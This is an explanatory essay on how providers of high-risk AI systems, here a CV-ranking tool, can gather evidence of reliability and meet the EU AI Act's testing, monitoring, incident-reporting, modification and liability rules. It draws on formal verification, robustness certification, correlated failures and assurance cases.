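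A proof also relies on assumptions about the processor, the operating system and the checker, and testing can help examine them. *Keel* (2026) fed about 64 million altered inputs to a verified program that runs inside an operating system's kernel, to see whether the compiled code behaved on a real machine as the proof assumed. The program did not crash on any of them.

### Proving the wrong statement

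Now that AI systems can write proofs easily, more of the risk is that the theorem doesn't say what was intended. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which researchers gave an AI system a false piece of school algebra: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. When the system translated the statement into formal language, it made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the formal theorem is true only because its condition is never met, and a proof checker will accept a proof of it.

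Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the expert's role. But Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found the same problem when they audited a set of 161 programming tasks with formal specifications. The specification was arguably wrong in 80 of them, although the people who compiled the set had accepted every one. An assessor who receives a proof should therefore spend most of their time checking the theorem and its assumptions.

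### Proofs about neural networks

The tool's text reader is a neural network, so its behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers instead of rules an engineer could follow. Researchers usually try to prove a modest property of such networks, called local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input if no change to that input, up to a stated size, alters its answer. For a scanned CV, this might mean that the network still reads a certain digit as a 9 even if every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker.

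One way to prove this is to send ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Suppose one unit of the network receives the brightness of two pixels, a and b, and computes

max(0, 2a − b − 0.6)

If a is 0.5 and b is 0.2, the output is 0.2. If each pixel can vary by up to 0.1 in either direction, the sum ranges from −0.1 (when a is 0.4 and b is 0.3) to 0.5 (when a is 0.6 and b is 0.1). The unit replaces negative numbers with zero, so its output must lie between 0 and 0.5. If the network's answer can change only when this output exceeds 0.7, the answer stays the same for all of the infinitely many combinations in the range.

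The ranges become too wide as they pass through more layers. Suppose two units always output the same number, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a third unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method treats the two numbers as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. As a result, the method may be unable to prove a property that is true.

An exact method has to consider two cases for each unit. Either the sum is negative and the output is zero, or the sum passes through unchanged. Two units give up to four combinations, and 300 units give up to 2^300, a number with 91 digits. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle. Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. Their solver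 splits a unit into two cases only when necessary, and often a unit never needs splitting. It could handle networks ten times as large as earlier methods could, including those of a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions, which had 300 units each.

Verifiers have improved a lot since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winning verifier solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track within the time limits. It proved that the property held in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Nearly a third of the problems concerned networks with only about 4,000 parameters. The largest network had 138 million, while a large language model can have hundreds of billions.

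Those small networks are the closest thing in the competition to a CV-ranking tool, because they classify text. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies the numbers. The researchers reword a sentence several ways and draw a box around the resulting numbers. The verifiers then try to prove that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a rewording the researchers didn't think of may fall outside the box.

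Networks that are easier to certify tend to be less accurate. One image classifier in the competition, trained for certification, classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the images, a verifier could also prove that the answer would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For a similar network designed to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

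Verifiers can be wrong. The tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The organisers want every tool to eventually supply a proof that a separate program can check, as Claude did for the software libraries.

### Certificates from random sampling

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes a method for networks too large for exact verification. The company makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. If the network gives the same answer for nearly all the noisy copies, a small change to the original image can't change the majority. The size of the change it can withstand is at least

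R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is the probability of the most common answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the company has to estimate it from a sample, and the limits of failure-free testing apply here too. Suppose σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the network reads a 9 in all of 1,000 noisy copies. With 95 per cent confidence, p is at least 0.997, and R is about 0.69. In an image of 10,000 pixels, this R would allow every pixel to change by about 0.007. With 100,000 copies, R would rise only to about 1.0.

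Each certificate has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. If the company certified one image from each of its 200,000 applications a year, it could expect up to 10,000 false certificates. Cohen and colleagues used 99.9 per cent confidence, which would reduce that to 200. The certificate applies to the majority answer, not to a single run of the network, so the product would also have to run the network on all those noisy copies.

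### Why nobody can prove that an applicant is qualified

A robustness certificate shows that a network's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly, but that answer can still be wrong. For example, a network that read every 9 as a 4 could be perfectly robust.

To prove that the tool never rejects a qualified applicant, the company would need a formal definition of "qualified" that gave a yes or no for every possible CV. Suppose a vacancy requires five years' experience in accounting. The definition would have to settle whether part-time years count in full, and whether keeping the books of a family restaurant counts at all. Employers would disagree about this, and many would decide only when they saw the CV. If the company could write a rule that settled every such case, it could use that rule instead of training a network to judge applicants.

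Even "the tool read the CV correctly" is too hard to formalise, because the definition would have to specify which patterns of dark pixels form the word "March". People can recognise the word when they see it, so the company can test the tool on 3,000 CVs, but without a formal definition it can't prove that the tool reads every CV correctly.

Ordinary software has a milder form of the problem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break a program's implicit rules without causing a failure that automated checks detect. For instance, the tool could count the same internship twice without crashing.

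Some useful properties can be stated without defining "qualified", because they compare two runs of the same system. For example, changing only the applicant's name shouldn't change the score, and adding a year of relevant experience shouldn't lower it. The 2026 competition introduced a format that can express such properties. A company might be able to prove them for a small network that does the final ranking, but not for a language model that prepares its input.

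### Do two systems fail independently?

If the company can't prove that its text reader is correct, it could add a second one as a backup, as Article 15 suggests. If each reader misreads 1 CV in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will misread the same CV only 1 time in 10,000, or 20 times a year.

But some CVs are harder than others for any reader. Suppose 2 per cent of CVs are faint photographs, and each reader misreads half of these and nothing else. Each reader still misreads 1 CV in 100, but both will misread a quarter of the photographs, which is 1 CV in 200, or 1,000 a year. If they make the same mistakes, comparing their readings won't reveal these errors. The second reader then halves the number of undetected errors instead of dividing it by 100.

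Knight and Leveson showed the effect in an experiment published in 1986. They had 27 programmers at two universities independently write the same program from one specification. The program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They then ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, roughly ten times as many as expected if the versions had failed independently, and in two cases eight versions failed at once. The programmers were mostly students, so the effect may differ in size in industry, but experienced programmers also find the same parts of a problem difficult.

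AI models seem to have a similar problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but this finding gives no reason to expect the remaining mistakes to be independent.

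The company can still choose a second reader that is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. Two language models given the same image will probably share more mistakes than a language model and an ordinary program that extracts the text stored in the PDF. The company can also run both readers on the same test and count the CVs that both misread. If it finds none in 3,000, the upper confidence bound on joint errors is still about 1 in 1,000, and it can't multiply the two readers' separate bounds to get 1 in a million.

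An assessor could easily miss that a backup may fail along with the main system. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into practical checks, divided into controls and tests. It lists backup components and human fallback as controls, so an assessor would confirm that these exist. The assessor would also need a test to find out how often the backup and the main system fail together.

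### Putting the evidence together

The company now has several kinds of evidence, none of which is enough alone. An assurance case is a structured argument for why the evidence as a whole should support a claim about the system's safety in a given use. Makers of railways, nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written such cases for decades. The AI Act doesn't require one, and the risk management file lists what could go wrong without making this argument.

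Suppose the company claims that, for typed CVs in two languages, the tool wrongly rejects at most 1 applicant in 1,000 because of a misreading. This claim is true if the four claims below are true.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt | How to test the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool rarely misreads the test CVs | No failures in 3,000 applications | The labels may be wrong | A second team relabels a random sample |
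| The test CVs resemble real ones | Sample from 40 employers | A new customer may have different applicants | Compare its first 500 CVs with the sample |
| The tool never ranks CVs with conflicting dates | Machine-checked proof | The theorem may define "conflict" too narrowly | A recruiter supplies 50 odd CVs |
| Employers use the version tested | Digital fingerprint of the software | The rented model may have changed | Rerun a fixed set of CVs every night |

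The table makes it plain that the 3,000 clean results support the main claim only if the second and fourth claims are also true.

### Combining a test with earlier evidence

An assurance case in words does not quantify how much the other evidence adds to what the test shows. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to calculate this. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out an early version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

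An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. The conservative method needs only one statement and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose that before the test the company is 80 per cent sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, because of the proof, the second text reader and the record of an earlier version. It wants to claim a rate of at most 1 in 1,000. In the worst case consistent with its statement, there is an 80 per cent chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, and a 20 per cent chance that it is just above 1 in 1,000, where a clean test is least likely to expose it. After n applications without a failure, the probability that the claim is true is at least

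0.8 × 0.9999^n / (0.8 × 0.9999^n + 0.2 × 0.999^n)

For 3,000 applications, this is about 98 per cent.

| Belief before the test that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Probability of at most 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 clean applications | Clean applications needed for 95 per cent probability |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | about 1,730 |
| 50% | 94% | about 3,270 |
| 10% | 62% | about 5,710 |

Unlike the upper confidence bound, these figures are probabilities that the claim is true, but they depend on the belief in the first column. With a thousand or more clean applications, the test has a large effect on the figures, and a longer test can persuade a sceptic who starts at 10 per cent.

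The reverse is true for the lift doors. Suppose the maker is 90 per cent sure that its software contains no fault that could close the doors on a passenger. After six months of clean trials with 100 lifts, or 18 million operations, the probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 million rises only to about 91.5 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take about 75 million operations, or two years, compared with eight years for the test alone. But nearly all of that confidence comes from the initial 90 per cent, so an assessor would have to examine the reasons for that figure very closely.

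### Does an assurance case invite confirmation bias?

Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with Knight, has also criticised assurance cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

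In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol plane caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. The CV-ranking company could be tempted to do the same, especially when it decides whether it is 80 or 50 per cent sure of its own product.

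In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby respond by making doubts part of the case, and they call each recorded doubt a defeater. Whoever writes the case must refute the defeater with evidence, change the system or the claim, or openly accept that some doubt remains. The two right-hand columns of the table apply this method in a simple form. If the second team found wrong labels, the company would have to correct the test result before continuing to rely on the first claim.

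This seems a good answer to part of the criticism, because it makes a doubt harder to forget once somebody has raised it. But the company could still fill the column with doubts it knows it can refute. It would do better to pay an outsider for each defeater its engineers can't answer, and to let that person see the tool before reading the argument for it.

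## What happens when errors appear after the system is on sale?

The provider of the CV-ranking tool must keep looking for errors after the tool goes on sale, and must correct any that put it in breach of the Act. Employers have to help, and authorities can intervene. But these measures help a wrongly rejected applicant only if somebody notices the mistake. The applicant may not notice it, because the rejection letter is usually the same for everyone.

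### Monitoring plan and logs

The European Commission's current text of *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to check whether the system still meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. For the CV-ranking tool, that could mean checking whether it favours CVs written by the language model it runs on.

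The provider describes all this in a post-market monitoring plan. The plan is part of the technical documentation, so it must exist before the conformity assessment. Under the original Act, the Commission had to prescribe a template by February 2026. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The European Union said this would let providers fit their monitoring to their own organisation. A company that waits for the template will have three months to write its plan and finish its assessment before the rules apply.

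Much of the data will come from the system's automatic logs. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Except for remote biometric identification, the Act leaves the exact contents to the provider. A log will show that a tool misread the dates on a CV only if it includes the dates the tool extracted as well as the applicant's score. If an applicant complains after eight months, the log may already have been deleted, and data protection law gives employers a reason to delete such records early.

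| Situation | Who must act | What they must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | Deployer | Follow the instructions and watch how the system works | Throughout use |
| Normal use | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data | Throughout the system's lifetime |
| Deployer finds a serious incident | Deployer | Inform the provider first, then the distributor or importer and the authority | Immediately |
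| Provider learns of a serious incident | Provider | Report it to the authority, investigate and correct the fault | Report within 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Authority receives the report | Market surveillance authority | Take appropriate measures | 7 days |
| System doesn't comply with the Act | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers | Immediately |

### What can monitoring detect?

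If the tool wrongly rejects 200 qualified applicants a year and reviewers check a random 1 per cent of all rejections, they will find about two of the 200. If three quarters of the 200,000 applications are rejected, the reviewers have to read 1,500 CVs to find those two, which takes 250 hours at ten minutes each.

In about 13 per cent of years the reviewers would find no cases, and a manager might conclude that the tool had stopped making mistakes. If they find two, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true number runs from about 24 to 720. The count is also a poor way to detect a rise in the failure rate. If the rate doubled, the reviewers would find four cases a year on average, but they would find four or more in one year out of seven even if the rate had not changed.

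Under the company's risk management file, two confirmed misreadings in a quarter trigger a new review of the entry on two-column CVs. Even if all 200 failures involved such CVs, the reviewers would confirm only one every six months on average. The chance of confirming two or more in a given quarter is about 9 per cent, so in roughly two years out of three, the misreadings would not trigger a review.

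The company can find far more errors with the same effort by choosing which CVs to review. Suppose a second text reader disagrees with the first on 3,000 of the rejected CVs, and these include half of the 200 failures. If the reviewers read 1,200 of these CVs, they will find about 40 failures. They should spend the remaining time on 300 CVs chosen at random from the other rejections, to look for errors that both text readers make. They will probably find none in any one year.

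Monitoring is better at detecting sudden changes than errors that were present from the start. If a quarter of a university's graduates normally rank above the cut-off, and almost none do after its careers office issues a new template, a simple chart of results by university will show the drop. If the error had been there since the first day, the chart would show a low but steady line, which the company could easily mistake for a fact about the applicants.

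### Why uncontested errors stay invisible

Employers never meet the applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects. Usually only the applicant knows enough to spot the error, but the applicant doesn't see what the tool recorded.

Two provisions of the Act help a little. Employers must tell applicants when they use a high-risk system, and under Article 86 an applicant significantly affected by a decision can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An applicant told that the tool had credited them with eight months' experience instead of eight years would see the problem at once. But applicants have to ask for the explanation, and someone who has sent off 60 applications has little reason to pursue one rejection.

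A provider that relies on complaints can also misjudge who is affected. Suppose 150 of the 200 applicants wrongly rejected each year were educated abroad, and 1 in 500 of them complains, compared with 1 in 50 of the rest. On average, the applicants educated abroad would make about one complaint every three years, and the others would make one a year, even though those educated abroad account for three quarters of the wrongful rejections.

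### Which errors must the provider report?

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

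The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it has established that a link with the system is at least reasonably likely. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or the deployer became aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The first report may be incomplete. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not change the system in a way that could hide the cause of the incident.

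For the CV-ranking tool, the third kind of harm matters most. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) mentions recruitment systems that discard highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. It counts misclassifications as possible incidents, but would limit reports to infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". The Commission reasons that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that required no action.

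On that reading, the provider probably doesn't have to report the tool's 200 wrongful rejections if they are scattered at random, but probably does if most of the people rejected belong to one ethnic minority. If that pattern occurs in three countries at once, the reporting deadline could be two days. The provider needs to know who the 200 people are to tell these cases apart, but its reviewers have found only two of them.

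The article *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the vague threshold for a serious incident. The Act doesn't limit the third kind of harm to large-scale infringements, so a court could disagree with the draft. The time limit for reporting starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a company that looks harder for discrimination will have more to report than a competitor that does only the required checks.

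The draft gives deployers 24 hours to inform the provider. If they can't reach the provider, they take over its reporting duties. If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider reports to that office instead of a national authority. Under the AI Act, makers of medical devices report only infringements of fundamental rights, because medical device law already covers injuries.

The duty to report has formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the provisions that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so providers seem to have nothing to report yet.

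### Correction, withdrawal and recall

A provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must act immediately, even if there has been no serious incident. The European Commission's *Article 20* lists four options: bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further sales. A recall also covers systems that customers already have, and can mean taking them out of service. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities and any notified body that certified the system.

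If the provider does nothing, a market surveillance authority can order it to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days. The authority can also demand measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

If a CV-screening tool runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can recall it within minutes by switching it off, which is much easier than finding every faulty lift in Europe. But switching it off doesn't reverse earlier rejections. Article 20 requires the provider to correct the system but doesn't require it to trace the applicants who were wrongly rejected. An employer could run the last six months of CVs through the corrected tool and invite the missed applicants to apply again, and a good provider would suggest this, but most of the vacancies would be filled by then.

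It is also unclear when errors amount to a breach. Suppose the company's technical documentation gives a residual risk of up to 1 in 1,000, or 200 wrongly rejected applicants a year. If the tool wrongly rejects 200 people in a year, it is performing as documented. The two cases the reviewers find give the company no obvious reason to think the tool breaches the Act, although the company should correct the two records and look for the cause. It would have reason to think so if better monitoring showed a failure rate of 1 in 240.

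### When does a change require a new assessment?

Correcting an error means changing the system, and the Act requires a new conformity assessment for changes it calls substantial modifications. These are changes after sale that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affect compliance with the requirements or alter the intended purpose. Article 43(4), in the European Commission's version, requires the new assessment even if only an existing customer uses the changed system.

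| Change to the CV-ranking tool | New assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Larger type on the recruiter's screen | No | It doesn't affect compliance |
| Monthly retraining within limits set in the documentation | No | The provider planned it at the first assessment |
| An unplanned new text reader | Probably | Accuracy and robustness may change |
| The supplier replaces the language model | Probably | The effect is similar, even if the provider didn't want the change |
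| Sale of the tool for choosing staff for promotion | Yes | The intended purpose changes |

Article 43(4) makes an explicit exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Without this exception, a system that updated itself every night might need a new assessment after each update. The general definition of a substantial change also excludes planned changes, so a provider that retrains its system by hand can probably avoid a new assessment by documenting the changes in advance.

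The Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. A plan that said only "We will retrain the tool to improve it" would permit almost anything. A more useful plan would name the part that may change, the data for retraining, the test each new version must pass, and the result that would make the company go back to the old version. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts similar plans for medical devices and asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for testing them and an assessment of their impact.

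The definition covers changes that "affect" compliance, whether they make the system better or worse. If the company discovers that its text reader fails on a new template, replacing the reader may trigger a new assessment even though the replacement is better. Under internal control, this means repeating the provider's own checks. If a notified body is involved, the worse version may stay in use for months during the delay. A provider can avoid some of this by planning for likely repairs, but not when the fault is one it didn't foresee.

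If an employer makes the substantial modification and so becomes the provider, the amended Article 25(2) requires the original company to give the employer sufficient technical documentation, technical access and information about known limitations and failure modes.

### Is an updated model still the one that passed?

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After the system passes its assessment, an outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients. The provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds rules to reduce unfairness towards older people and changes how the system explains its results. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy remains stable, so the provider insists it is still the same system, but many doctors disagree and want a new assessment.

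Ferrario argues that a system remains the same only if three things do not change: its function, the list of commitments by which people judge whether it works properly, and how well it meets them overall. The hospital's system still sorts patients, but the fairness rules and new explanations change its commitments. Unless the provider planned those changes in advance, it is now a different system, even though its accuracy is the same. This fits the preamble to the Act, which treats a substantially modified system as "a new AI system".

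The third condition must allow some variation in performance, since otherwise every small fluctuation would create a new system. Ferrario proposes combining measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness into a few broad levels. Variation within a level would be harmless, but a fall to a lower level would prompt a new assessment.

This would help with gradual change. Suppose each monthly update of the CV-ranking tool raises its failure rate by a tenth. No single update looks substantial, and a test of a few thousand applications couldn't reliably detect the increase. After 12 updates the rate has risen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 320, and the tool wrongly rejects about 630 people a year instead of 200. A provider that compares each version only with the previous one may never notice, so it needs to compare each with the version it originally assessed.

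The combined level is the weaker part of the proposal. Ferrario would tolerate a temporary fall in one measure if the others remained high, so better accuracy for most applicants could offset worse results for a minority. The provider would also choose the weights, although it would have to declare and justify them. It seems safer to set a separate minimum for each important measure and require a new assessment when any measure falls below its minimum.

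Ferrario presents the framework as a way to think about audits, not a tested procedure, but the warning about incentives doesn't depend on the framework. New assessments cost money, so providers have a reason to describe each change as minor. Under internal control, the provider is also the first to decide whether a change requires a new assessment.

Ferrario also asks when two systems on sale at the same time count as the same system. Suppose the software company sells its CV-ranking tool under three brand names, and one customer discovers that its version misreads photographs. The Act has no test for whether the other two products are the same system and need the same correction. In this case the company should check all three, but an authority that saw only the brand names might not know that the other two existed.

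### Systems sold before the rules apply

Some systems will never have passed an assessment. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For the CV-ranking tool, the rules take effect on 2 December 2027.

According to the preamble to the 2026 amendment, a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the date can keep selling units of the same type and model without an assessment, as long as the design stays unchanged. This is generous by the standards of EU product law, which normally applies to each unit separately. A toy sold today, for example, must meet today's rules even if the maker sold identical ones last year.

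One objection to this is that an unassessed design could stay on sale indefinitely. A company could sell its tool to one employer in November 2027 and to hundreds more over the following years, while a competitor that launched an equally good tool in January 2028 would have to complete the whole procedure. The exempt company would also have a reason not to improve its product, because a significant change would end the exemption.

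The exemption also seems to cover the duties after sale, since under Article 111(2) only the Act's bans on certain practices apply to exempt tools. Their providers would not need a monitoring plan or have to report serious incidents under the Act, so authorities could know least about the systems that nobody has assessed.

One argument for the rule is that, without it, companies that acted lawfully would have to reconstruct test records and design decisions from years earlier, or withdraw products that customers rely on. The exemption may also be shorter for AI than the wording suggests, because language model suppliers retire old versions and a tool that nobody has updated will soon handle new CV templates poorly. A simple scoring model that runs on the employer's own computers could stay in use much longer.

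Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. If a city council and a supermarket both bought the tool in 2027, the Act would protect the council's applicants by that date but might never protect the supermarket's.

### Who pays for the damage?

The AI Act contains no right to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, almost a year before the first high-risk rules apply.

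Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, its courts can't apply the directive directly against a private company, but they must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible. In some circumstances, the injured person can also claim damages from the state.

Suppose lift-door software closes the doors on a passenger and breaks her wrist. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The court must presume a defect in any of these cases:

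- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the passenger shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Lift doors that close on someone have obviously malfunctioned, so the passenger may not need to see the test records. Once the AI Act's requirements apply to lifts in August 2028, a breach of them could also support her claim.

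The CE mark doesn't protect the manufacturer from liability. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so it can meet every written requirement and still be defective. A court will take compliance into account, but compliance is a defence only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect.

Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997, under the previous directive, that this knowledge means the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the particular manufacturer knew. A manufacturer that could have found the fault with a larger test therefore probably can't defend itself by arguing that the test was too expensive.

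A fault deep inside a neural network is a harder case, because the manufacturer may know that such faults exist but have no practical way to find a particular one. A German ruling from 1995 suggests that the defence would still fail. A bottle of mineral water had exploded and injured a child, and the Federal Court of Justice refused the defence because the danger of damaged bottles was well known, even if nobody could detect every one. Courts may take a different view of neural networks. Member states can also exclude the defence, within limits, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive.

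Manufacturers can also be liable for a defect that an update introduces after sale, or for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe, as long as the software is within their control.

None of this helps the wrongly rejected job applicant much. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. Its preamble states that pure economic loss and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under it. A lost interview is at most an economic loss. The applicant might have a claim under discrimination law, usually against the employer, or under data protection law if the tool recorded false information about them. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

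### Does monitoring make up for limited testing?

The first argument for relying on monitoring is that any test before sale is small. If a medicine harms 1 patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients will miss the problem about three times out of four. Regulators approve medicines knowing this, then collect reports from doctors. The CV-ranking tool handles 200,000 applications a year, with real recruiters and the layouts applicants actually use, so its use could provide evidence that no affordable test can match. Delay also does harm if the old system is worse. If tired recruiters wrongly reject 400 people a year and the tool would wrongly reject 200, another year of testing means 200 more wrongful rejections.

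Relying on monitoring saves the company the cost of a longer test, but the objection is that somebody has to suffer a failure before monitoring can detect it. At two discoveries a year, the company would need about five years to confirm ten cases, and by then the tool would have wrongly rejected about 1,000 people. Those people didn't agree to take part in a test, most don't know that they did, and product liability law doesn't compensate them for a lost interview.

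The argument from medicines works best when people notice harm and can trace it to the product. Lift passengers notice when doors close on them, so monitoring will detect a dangerous fault, though someone may break a wrist before it does. With the CV-ranking tool, the harm to each person is smaller, but nearly all of it goes unnoticed. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for a larger test unless the provider reviews much more than 1 per cent of rejections.

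The company can reduce the conflict by having rejections reviewed before they are sent. Suppose it starts with one employer that receives 10,000 applications, and recruiters check every proposed rejection. If three quarters of the applications end in rejection, the check takes about 1,250 hours. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, there will be about ten errors, and if the recruiters catch one, the applicant can still get an interview. The Act doesn't require a staged launch of this kind, but the company could write one into its monitoring plan and make wider sales depend on the result.
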